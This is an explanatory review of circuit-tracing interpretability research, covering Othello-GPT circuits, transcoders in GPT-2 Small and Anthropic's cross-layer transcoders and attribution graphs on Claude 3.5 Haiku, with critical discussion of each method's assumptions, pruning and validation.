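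The circuit needs two heads because it labels discs relative to the player whose turn it is. White made moves 6 and 8, so what was "mine" at move 6 is still "mine" at move 8. Black made move 7, so information from that move has to change its label, since black's discs are now the opponent's. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head applies the same linear map to every position it reads, so it can't keep the label for one player's moves and swap it for the other's. Two heads can handle both cases if each attends mostly to one player's moves. He and colleagues inferred from the attention patterns that head 5 attends to the current player's moves and head 2 to the opponent's.

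For each of the three contributors, the main head supplied 105% to 113% of the total that passed through the layer, so the other heads' combined contribution was small and negative.

This clearly explains how the three features contribute, but they account for only a small part of L2A474's activation. He and colleagues say that most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, because the model's features are redundant. If so, this small circuit describes the right mechanism and omits only duplicates. Checking this would require grouping the duplicates into families and adding up their contributions, which the team left for future work.

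Later evidence suggests that the mechanism is general. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes a "Previous Color Circuit" in the original eight-layer model. Most of its attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves and copy the colours of discs from those moves to the current one. Recent moves and moves that flipped a disc get more weight, so the result is a kind of weighted average of each disc's past colours.

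To test this account, its author kept only a few directions of the residual stream (the average activation and those for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped") and passed them through the attention layers. Over 64,000 games, the colours that probes read from the result matched those from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some layers, positions and squares. The author still calls the circuit a rough approximation. It closely resembles what He and colleagues found in one position of one game, but was tested on far more data.

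### Detecting a flipped disc

One of the three contributors, L1M379, already represents c-3 as white at move 8, although black had played there one move before. To explain this, He and colleagues applied ADC, their rule for MLP layers. The three largest contributors to L1M379 were features in the attention output of layer 0 that retrieve the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8. These discs were white on d-2, black on c-3 and white on b-4, all on one diagonal. Heads in layer 0 add the information about colour. One of the three features, L0A629, drew on two heads together, an early sign of what the team later studied as attention superposition.

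He and colleagues concluded that the MLP layer works as an AND gate: if a white, a black and a white disc lie in a row and white has just completed the row, the black disc flips. This is the obvious rule for such a position, but the ADC shares do not establish it. Consider two neurons with three inputs, each equal to 1:

- ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2) is an AND gate and outputs 1. ADC gives each input a share of 1 and the constant a share of −2.
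- ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c*) simply adds its inputs and outputs 3. ADC again gives each input a share of 1.

The AND gate and the sum have the same list of top contributors. Removing one input would distinguish them, because the AND gate would drop to 0 while the sum would drop only to 2. He and colleagues did not report such an intervention on this circuit. The three contributors also explain only why c-3 is white, but L1M379 covers d-4 as well.

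Other researchers have found a similar but less exact mechanism in the original model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, identified in earlier work, that is active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who moved. This neuron is also in the layer 1 MLP and also combines three squares in a line. But its condition doesn't include whose discs are on B4 and C4, or whether D4 holds a disc at all, so it must sometimes be wrong. On the "bag of heuristics" account, Othello-GPT has many such local rules, each usually right, rather than one general procedure for updating the board.

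The bachelor's thesis *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested a version of this idea for flips, and the test failed. It started from two examples in which attribution pointed to a single neuron that flipped a disc, and the weights of those neurons looked right. The author then matched neurons throughout the model to flipping rules. For each move, he or she kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced all the others with their average activations. If the matching were right, the model should still have flipped the correct discs. In most layers it did no better than when every neuron was replaced, and it did better only in the later layers, where many neurons were left in place.

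The author tested only one set of rules and did not rule out a bug in the code. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the Fudan circuit, which also rests on a clean example and plausible attributions. L1M379 may well work as described in this game, while most flips in other games depend on a more diffuse mechanism.

### Attending to the opponent's moves

The two circuits above take the attention weights as given. He et al. used the QK rule to explain head 0 in layer 1, a head that attends to the opponent's moves. They split its attention score from token 14 (a black move) to token 13 (a white move) into contributions from pairs of features.

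For token 13, the most important terms were its position embedding (a vector that the model adds to each token to mark its place in the sequence) and two features from layer 0, L0M847 and L0A659. All three indicate a white move. For token 14, the position embedding and L0A195 indicate a black move. So the score is high because the two tokens belong to different players. The position embedding can supply much of this information, since black moves first and the players alternate unless one has no legal move and must pass.

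One high score doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the head must also give low scores to the player's own moves. Comparing it with the score from token 14 to token 12, another black move, would show whether the same terms turn negative. The account is still plausible, and He and colleagues say the head's behaviour here is relatively universal across inputs, so it depends less on the choice of game than the other two circuits do.

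It also fits a measurement on the original model. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found that attention patterns hardly change from game to game. The variance of the attention weights was 0.0007 on average, or a typical deviation of about 0.03. One would expect this if the heads depend mostly on a move's position in the sequence and little on which square the player chose.

This makes Othello-GPT an easy case for the Fudan method, because the attention weights that the OV rule holds constant hardly vary anyway. In a language model, by contrast, an induction head's attention weights depend heavily on the words in the prompt.

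### From the board to legal moves

The three circuits cover the early and middle layers. In their introduction, He and colleagues write that the experiments reveal a large part of the model's internal information flow, but later they say that they don't claim a universal understanding of Othello-GPT and are presenting representative cases with clean structures. For the last step, from the board to a legal move, they report features but no detailed circuit.

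Singh and colleagues studied this step in the original model. For every MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict the neuron's activation from the true board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Typical rules describe a line of discs that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal ending at a certain square.

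Singh and colleagues then intervened on the model, which the Fudan paper had not done. For each square, they switched off the neurons that respond to one line, and compared boards where that line made the move legal with boards where a different line did. Excluding the 12 squares next to the centre, where the effect was less specific, the probability of the move fell by 0.062 when the line made the move legal and by 0.031 when a different line did. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. So the neurons do have the specific role identified using the trees. But the move usually kept some of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms they missed. One reason may be the same redundancy that spread the credit for L2A474 over many similar features.

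Late in the game, the model may be able to predict legal moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first read every square correctly with the layer where the model's legal moves were first correct. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. One possible reason is that most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule would be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these endgames, so the team suggested that several circuits work in parallel.

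The Fudan features hint at what such a rule might use. Features for empty squares were common in the last attention layer, even though Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy right after the original model's first attention layer. The last attention layer may be collecting this information again for the final MLP layer. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found that the original model's final MLP layer could predict legal moves from just the last attention output and the residual stream after layer 0. The error rate of its top prediction rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%.

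A circuit method could be most useful for studying errors, and He and colleagues proposed tracing errors to the features that cause them. They suspected that the OV circuit sometimes retrieves outdated colours from earlier moves and that newer features fail to cancel those colours. The weighted average in the "Previous Color Circuit" could produce such mistakes.

Cao and colleagues have since studied illegal moves in the original model, though without tracing circuits. The total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. They tried to detect rule violations by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. With the raw residual stream, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time. The best of eight types of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%, but some of the others gave no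 improvement. The detector does not identify which rule an illegal move broke or which features led to it.

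## What changed when transcoders took the place of MLP layers?

In Othello-GPT, the Fudan team used ADC to trace features back through each MLP layer, and each contribution they calculated depended on the gates of all the layer's neurons. In May 2024, Ge and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small with transcoders. They could then write one feature's contribution to another as a fixed weight times an activation, and trace circuits in a model of English text instead of a board game.

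### How a transcoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, which is why an early draft by Ge and colleagues has the name "skip SAE" for it. Only the target of the training changes:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

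Here $x$ is the residual stream just before the MLP layer and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output. An autoencoder on the layer's output shows what the layer added to the stream, but explaining why still requires going through the neurons. A transcoder removes that step, because a feature's row of $W_E$ determines when it is active and its column of $W_D$ is what it adds to the stream.

Ge and colleagues found that transcoders had both better reconstruction and fewer active features than autoencoders on the MLP outputs in 8 of the 12 layers. One might have expected transcoders to fit worse, since they have to imitate a computation as well as describe its result sparsely.

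### Edges with fixed weights

Take an upstream feature $k$ with direction $d_k$ and strength $c_k$, and a transcoder feature in a later layer whose encoder row is $e$. If the later feature is active, its ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the contribution of $k$ is

$$c_k \left(e^{\top} d_k\right)$$

The factor in brackets contains only weights, so it is the same for every input, a property called edge invariance. A path through an attention head also includes the head's OV matrix and its attention weight, as in the OV rule. The attention weight and the LayerNorm scale vary from prompt to prompt, so the invariance holds only when both are fixed.

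ADC does not give a constant weight between two features. Suppose two neurons connect an upstream feature to a downstream one, and the first passes on 0.6 per unit of the upstream feature while the second passes on −0.1. The weight of the connection is 0.5 when both gates are open, 0.6 when only the first is open, −0.1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, and their gates open gradually, so a weight measured on one prompt does not reliably predict the weight on another. If a transcoder has a weight of 0.5 between two features, an upstream strength of 2 always contributes 1 and a strength of 4 contributes 2, provided the downstream feature is active.

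*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which traces circuits in a biology model, prefers transcoders to autoencoders because a description that holds across inputs is more useful for its aim of explaining a model's general behaviour.

The proviso about active features matters because a transcoder feature also has a gate. Ge and colleagues write that their graph is linear without any approximation of a nonlinear function. This is true of the values in a single run, but ADC shares also add up exactly in that case. The graph also shares two limitations with ADC: an edge can overstate the effect of removing a feature, and a feature that switches another one off receives no attribution for doing so.

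Ge and colleagues concede that ignoring inactive units would also make an ordinary MLP linear. In their view, the advantage of transcoders is that their features are interpretable, while an MLP layer's neurons mostly aren't. That advantage depends on the transcoder being a good substitute for the layer. A preliminary 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same output in different ways. A transcoder could likewise predict an MLP layer's output well by a mechanism that the layer doesn't use.

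### The linear graph of GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 12 MLP layers and an autoencoder for each of the 12 attention outputs. Each dictionary had 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Training each one on a billion tokens of web text took 20 hours on one GPU. They also decomposed the token embeddings.

With the attention weights fixed, every active feature is a weighted sum of features below it. These sums form a graph with a single root, the logit to be explained. Its leaves, the nodes without inputs, are the embedding features, the position embeddings and the error nodes, which hold whatever the dictionaries failed to reproduce. After building the graph, the team uses the QK rule to explain the scores of the important attention heads.

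The graph is far too big to read. The team's figures for each dictionary add up to about 1,850 active features per token, so the graph for a 14-token sentence has roughly 26,000 nodes. Ge and colleagues inspected the largest direct contributions by hand for small local circuits, but they needed automatic pruning for whole circuits, from the tokens to the logit.

### Hierarchical Attribution

The usual way to prune a graph is to compute an attribution score for each node, then discard the nodes below a threshold. The score is the node's activation multiplied by the gradient of the root with respect to that activation. In a linear graph, this equals the node's total contribution to the root along all paths, and one backward pass computes every score. Hierarchical Attribution discards nodes during the backward pass rather than after it. It works backward from the logit and stops the gradient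 at any node that falls below the threshold, so the scores of earlier nodes include only contributions along the surviving paths.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and an early feature contributes 0.8 to the logit, half through each of two later features with scores of 0.4. Standard attribution discards both later features but keeps the early one, which then has no connection to the logit. Hierarchical Attribution reaches the later features first and stops at both, so the early feature's score becomes 0 and it is discarded too.

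Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 prompts from the indirect object identification task, at 30 thresholds each. With the same number of nodes remaining, the hierarchical version consistently recovered more of the logit.

But a subgraph can score well on that measure by leaving out evidence against the model's answer. The published algorithm compares each node's signed score with a positive threshold, so it discards every node that lowers the logit. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit along one path and subtracts 0.8 along another. Its score is 0.2, but if the algorithm cuts the negative path first, the score becomes 1. Cutting negative paths also raises the recovered logit.

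### A theorem about leaves

To measure how much of the logit a subgraph recovers, Ge and colleagues use the theorem that the root's value equals the sum of the leaves' attribution scores. They prove this by replacing the root with the weighted sum of its inputs, then replacing each input in the same way until only leaves remain. The measurement doesn't require running the model again.

This works only if each node exactly equals the weighted sum of its inputs. A transcoder feature doesn't, because its activation includes the encoder bias. In the earlier "Harry Potter" example, the target received 2.1 from other features and had a bias of −0.6, so its activation was 1.5, but the leaves would add up to 2.1. The proof has no term for the bias, and the paper's list of leaves doesn't include it. Treating each bias as another leaf with a constant value easily fixes this, but then some of the logit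 comes from constants that the prompt doesn't explain.

A second gap is harder to close. The theorem is supposed to hold for any subgraph, which requires every feature to stay active after pruning. Suppose a feature receives inputs of 1.0 and 0.4 and has a bias of −0.6, so its activation is 0.8. If the algorithm prunes the input of 1.0, the total falls to −0.2. A ReLU would then output 0, but the linear graph would pass on −0.2, or 0.4 if it ignores the bias.

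Ge and colleagues say that their evaluation gives a circuit's causal effect without any intervention, and so avoids self-repair. More accurately, it measures the circuit's share of the logit in one run. It does not show what the model would do if only those features were left.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already used a test that does show this. They set every node outside a circuit to its average value, ran the model and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

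$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, for example how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node set to its average value. The score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The first two layers were left intact because features there tend to respond to specific words. The title claim of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) contradicts this comparison with neurons.

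Even a sensible-looking circuit can do badly on this test. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They could describe an understandable algorithm from these nodes, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. Without a comparable score for the Fudan circuits, it is hard to know how complete they are.

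### The cost of leaving out the errors

Before any other pruning, Ge and colleagues remove all error nodes, on the grounds that nobody can interpret them. They acknowledge that the errors tend to help the model's performance, but they don't discuss how much of the logit removing them discards.

OpenMOSS's transcoders failed to reproduce between 6% and 27% of the variance of the MLP outputs, and its autoencoders missed between 8% and 31% for attention. These errors compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's value came from errors in the layer below, only 41% of the logit would still be traceable after four steps back.

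Ge and colleagues replaced one MLP layer at a time with a transcoder and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Each replacement kept between 77% and 99.7% of the layer's benefit. The only figure for replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small together comes from another team's transcoders, in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). The model's loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by almost half.

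Marks and colleagues kept the errors as nodes and tested the effect of removing them. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the model, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The second test is closer to the Fudan setup, but its result isn't very reassuring because the residual-stream errors were still in place and may have carried much of the missing information. Marks and colleagues' dictionaries were also more accurate than Fudan's, leaving only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained.

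### Brackets and repeated words

The circuits that Ge and colleagues found by hand are less exposed to these problems because they are short and include negative contributions. In the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0), the team found features that activate on text inside brackets, and more strongly inside nested brackets. They traced a feature for square brackets on a string of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4".

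A feature for "[" in the first MLP layer supplied 104% of the activation at one of the 1s, 103% at the 2 and 314% at the 3. The figure is so high at the 3 because the inner bracket has just closed, and a feature for "]" subtracts most of what the two opening brackets add. On average, 84% of the contribution from "[" went through a single attention head, and the suppression by "]" used the same head. That head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a constant bias term. Its attention to an opening bracket fades as the sentence continues, which explains why the activation is stronger just after a bracket.

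So the model has something like a counter that opening brackets increase and closing brackets decrease. Hierarchical Attribution would have missed half of this mechanism because it discards negative contributions.

The second local circuit is a real case of the induction that the "Harry Potter" example illustrated. The prompt was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." A feature that raises the logits of single capital letters, in this case "M", activates on the second "Web".

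- One "M" feature from the first MLP layer, at the first "M", supplied 35.0% of the activation. Seven others, for "M" or for single capital letters, supplied another 33.0%. Most of this went through one head in layer 5, a known induction head.
- The head attends to the first "M" because a "Web" feature at the current position matches a "previous token was Web" feature there.
- The "previous token was Web" feature comes mainly from a head in layer 2 that looks one token back. It finds the previous token with features that carry information about position.

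This analysis explains the activation, the attention and the source of the attention in the same terms, which a list of heads can't do. But about a third of the activation is spread over smaller contributors, and the analysis covers only one sentence.

### Two prompts with the same heads

In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and still does if the first two names are swapped. Earlier researchers identified the heads responsible but didn't distinguish between the two orders. Ge and colleagues used Hierarchical Attribution on both prompts and found those same heads each time, but with different features passing through them.

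| Step | "When John and Mary went…" | "When Mary and John went…" |
|---|---|---|
| What the model marks about "Mary" | It comes after "and" | It is probably a main topic of the text |
| What the second "John" retrieves | "John" had "and" after it | "John" was part of a pair joined by "and" |
| What the final "to" looks for | The name after "and" | The central person or object |
| Last step | A name-mover head copies "Mary" | A name-mover head copies "Mary" |

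Someone who looked only at attention heads would conclude that the model uses the same circuit for both prompts. If the feature-level explanation is right, the model uses two strategies, and the one for "When Mary and John" should be easier to confuse, because any other prominent name early in the text would also qualify.

Ge and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the circuits consist of completely different features. Their appendix lists several groups that play the same role in both, including those for "John", "and" and "Mary". They describe the interpretation as non-rigorous, and it rests on two prompts. A direct test, which the paper doesn't include, would be to switch off the "comes after 'and'" features. That should spoil the answer when John's name comes first but have little effect when Mary's does.

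### Who came first?

The idea of a transcoder predates all of these circuits. Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2024) described experiments with networks that take the residual stream before an MLP layer as input and predict the layer's output. According to the note, this should make circuit analysis much easier because the network's input and output weights both connect directly to the residual stream. The note reports interpretable features but no circuits, and its results are meant to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

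The Othello paper by He and colleagues followed in February and used ADC instead of transcoders. Anthropic's researchers recommended it in the March update of the Transformer Circuits Thread.

Also in March, Marks and colleagues published circuits of dictionary features in a language model, two months before the Fudan team did. They used autoencoders and estimated the effect of changing each feature by averaging gradients at ten points between its original and changed values. Because these gradients pass through the whole model, they can capture a feature's influence on attention weights, which the Fudan graphs hold fixed. However, the method gives no fixed edges, so the results depend on the inputs.

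Marks and colleagues were also the only ones to show a practical use. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Of the 67 features in the circuit behind its answers, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, many because they related to gender, and switched those off. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

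Dunefsky and colleagues published the first circuits with transcoders in a post on 30 April 2024. Ge and colleagues, the Fudan team, published theirs on 22 May, three weeks after the post but almost four weeks before Dunefsky and colleagues' full paper of 17 June. The Fudan team's early draft presents skip SAEs as a new method and cites neither the post nor Anthropic's note. The two teams most likely arrived at transcoder circuits independently, since they published so close together.

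Dunefsky and colleagues made more use of the fixed weights. They used them to find which earlier features could activate a later one on any input, then multiplied by the activations to see which ones did so on a particular prompt. Unlike the Fudan team, they also tested their method by using it to interpret features without looking at the text that activates them. For one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activates it confirmed this. They guessed wrong about another feature, which responds to economic statistics. Their paper compares transcoders with autoencoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Small.

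The Fudan team went further on attention than Dunefsky and colleagues, who took the attention weights as given. Ge and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features and trained a separate dictionary on attention outputs. Neither team had a sparse substitute for the attention layer itself. Anthropic had proposed one in its January note, a wide attention block with a sparsity penalty, but its researchers were still unsure how best to make it sparse.

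## How do Anthropic's attribution graphs work, and what do they leave out?

An attribution graph shows the computation behind a model's output on a single prompt. Its nodes include the input tokens, the features active on the prompt and the output logits, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, describes how to build these graphs. It names the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues as the work most similar to its own. Compared with the Fudan team, Anthropic used a different kind of transcoder, kept the reconstruction errors in the graph and ran far more intervention experiments. It also worked on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

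### Cross-layer transcoders

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream just before the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write to it. Training minimises the total squared error across all layers plus a penalty on active features.

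This design shortens the graphs. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying early information to keep it from being swamped by later additions. Transcoders trained separately for each layer have a new feature for every round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of length 7 containing only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But a shorter graph can be less accurate. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, and if the original model does the same, the CLT graph omits this interaction.

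Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token. Ge and colleagues' dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2 Small had many times more active features per token, although that count includes features for attention outputs.

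CLTs require a lot of compute because every feature needs a separate output direction for each layer it writes to. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that a CLT with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU.

### The full and the local replacement model

In the full replacement model, the CLT's predictions replace all the MLP outputs, while the attention layers run as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, the substitution often changes the answer, because each layer's errors alter the next layer's input and the CLT wasn't trained on such altered inputs.

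To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. If the true output is 2.0 in some direction and the CLT predicts 1.7, the error term is 0.3. The researchers also fix the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values in the original run, as the Fudan team had done.

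The local model reproduces the original's output exactly, however good or bad its features are. Even a CLT that always predicted zero would give an exact match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. The features are better judged by how much of the answer passes through them rather than through the error terms.

### Building and pruning the graph

As in the Fudan graphs, each edge is the source feature's strength multiplied by a weight. The weight is the sum of all the linear routes between the two features, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads in one or more layers. The error terms become error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

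Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. P receives equal amounts from a token and an error node, and Q receives all its input from the token. The token's influence on the logit is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.375.

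By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Because the algorithm uses absolute values, it can keep a node like Q that lowers the logit, whereas the Fudan team's Hierarchical Attribution discards all such nodes. But it also treats two large contributions as influential when they cancel each other out.

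The 0.625 in the example is the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that starts from the input tokens rather than from errors. *Circuit Tracing* compares scores on one prompt and reports 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. On unusual text, error nodes can dominate. When Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Ge and colleagues removed error nodes before pruning, which would have hidden this gap.

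Anthropic also examined the weights between features without reference to any prompt. These weights stay the same across inputs, which was one of the main reasons the Fudan team was drawn to transcoders, but Anthropic found them hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so features that never occur together can still have large weights between them. A significant proportion of the very largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. The weights became easier to interpret when the researchers took account of how often features were active together, or looked only at features involved in two-digit addition.

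### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in that model and measure the effect on later features and on the output.

Cross-layer features complicate interventions because one feature can write to several layers. If an experimenter adds a feature's output at layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may also cause a change at layer 3, so the effect at layer 3 would be counted twice. The researchers therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them at those values. MLP outputs can change in response to the intervention only after the last layer in the range.

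With attention fixed, the intervention uses the same linear weights as the graph, so a direct edge from A to B is almost certain to pass this test. The test is more informative if the graph also has an edge from B to C, because the change might not reach C in the original model.

On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at showing which influences are larger. The correlation does not reflect whether an effect is positive or negative. The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect effects that work by changing where a head attends.

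A broader test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), but the models diverged further with each layer. An explanation that depends on a long chain of features is therefore less trustworthy than one that covers a step or two.

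### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. Its first example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin" at 98% probability. Haiku might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand and found these connections:

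- **"Dallas", "state" and "capital"** stand for words in the prompt. Some features in the "capital" group respond to the exact word, others to the same idea in several languages.
- **"Texas"** contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. Its input comes from "Dallas", with a smaller contribution from "state".
- **"Say a capital"** contains features that raise the logits of capital cities in general. Its input comes from "capital".
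- **"Say Austin"** receives input from both "Texas" and "say a capital". One of its features is active on landmarks in central Texas, but its role here is to raise the logit of "Austin".
- **The "Austin" logit** receives input from "say Austin", and also directly from "Texas" and "say a capital".

There is also an edge straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin". So according to the graph, Haiku both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

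The interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* support the two-step path. When the researchers set the "Dallas" features to −2 times their normal strength, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features dropped to zero, while "say a capital" changed little. Haiku's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are capitals of the wrong states. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

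The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for other places, which they had found with similar prompts. The California features, for instance, came from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength, relative to normal | Haiku's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
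| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

This is good evidence that the representation of the state determines which capital Haiku names. The last three rows are weaker evidence about normal behaviour, because the features had to be amplified to eight times their usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

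Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published examples as successes, and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Replications and extensions

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds and displays these graphs and runs interventions. It works with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Anyone can also use it through the website Neuronpedia. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the site. They also repeated the Dallas example on Google's small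 open model Gemma-2-2B and again found "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, alongside a shortcut. In many other cases, they found too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, was a harder test because other researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small predicts a number greater than 11. Certain MLP neurons favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time.

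The CLT had features clearly relevant to the task, but they split the computation differently from the neurons. One feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could raise the score of 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. Many narrow features like this could together produce the same behaviour as the neurons. Part of the difference may be because Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many.

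Work in 2026 has made CLTs easier to train on open models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a paper from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how a CLT for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base chooses its active features. For each token, it keeps the 360 strongest features across all 36 layers, so layers that are harder to reconstruct can use more of them. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version with 452 active features. The replacement score rose only from 0.589 to 0.617, so more than a third of the influence on the output still started from errors. The team released the trained weights and also cites CLT-Forge, a 2026 open-source library for training CLTs and computing graphs.

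### What the graphs leave out

The graphs contain only active features, so they do not show which features the model has suppressed. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. When Haiku wrongly answers a question about someone it doesn't know, it may be because the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The graph for a single prompt would have given them no reason to look for these features.

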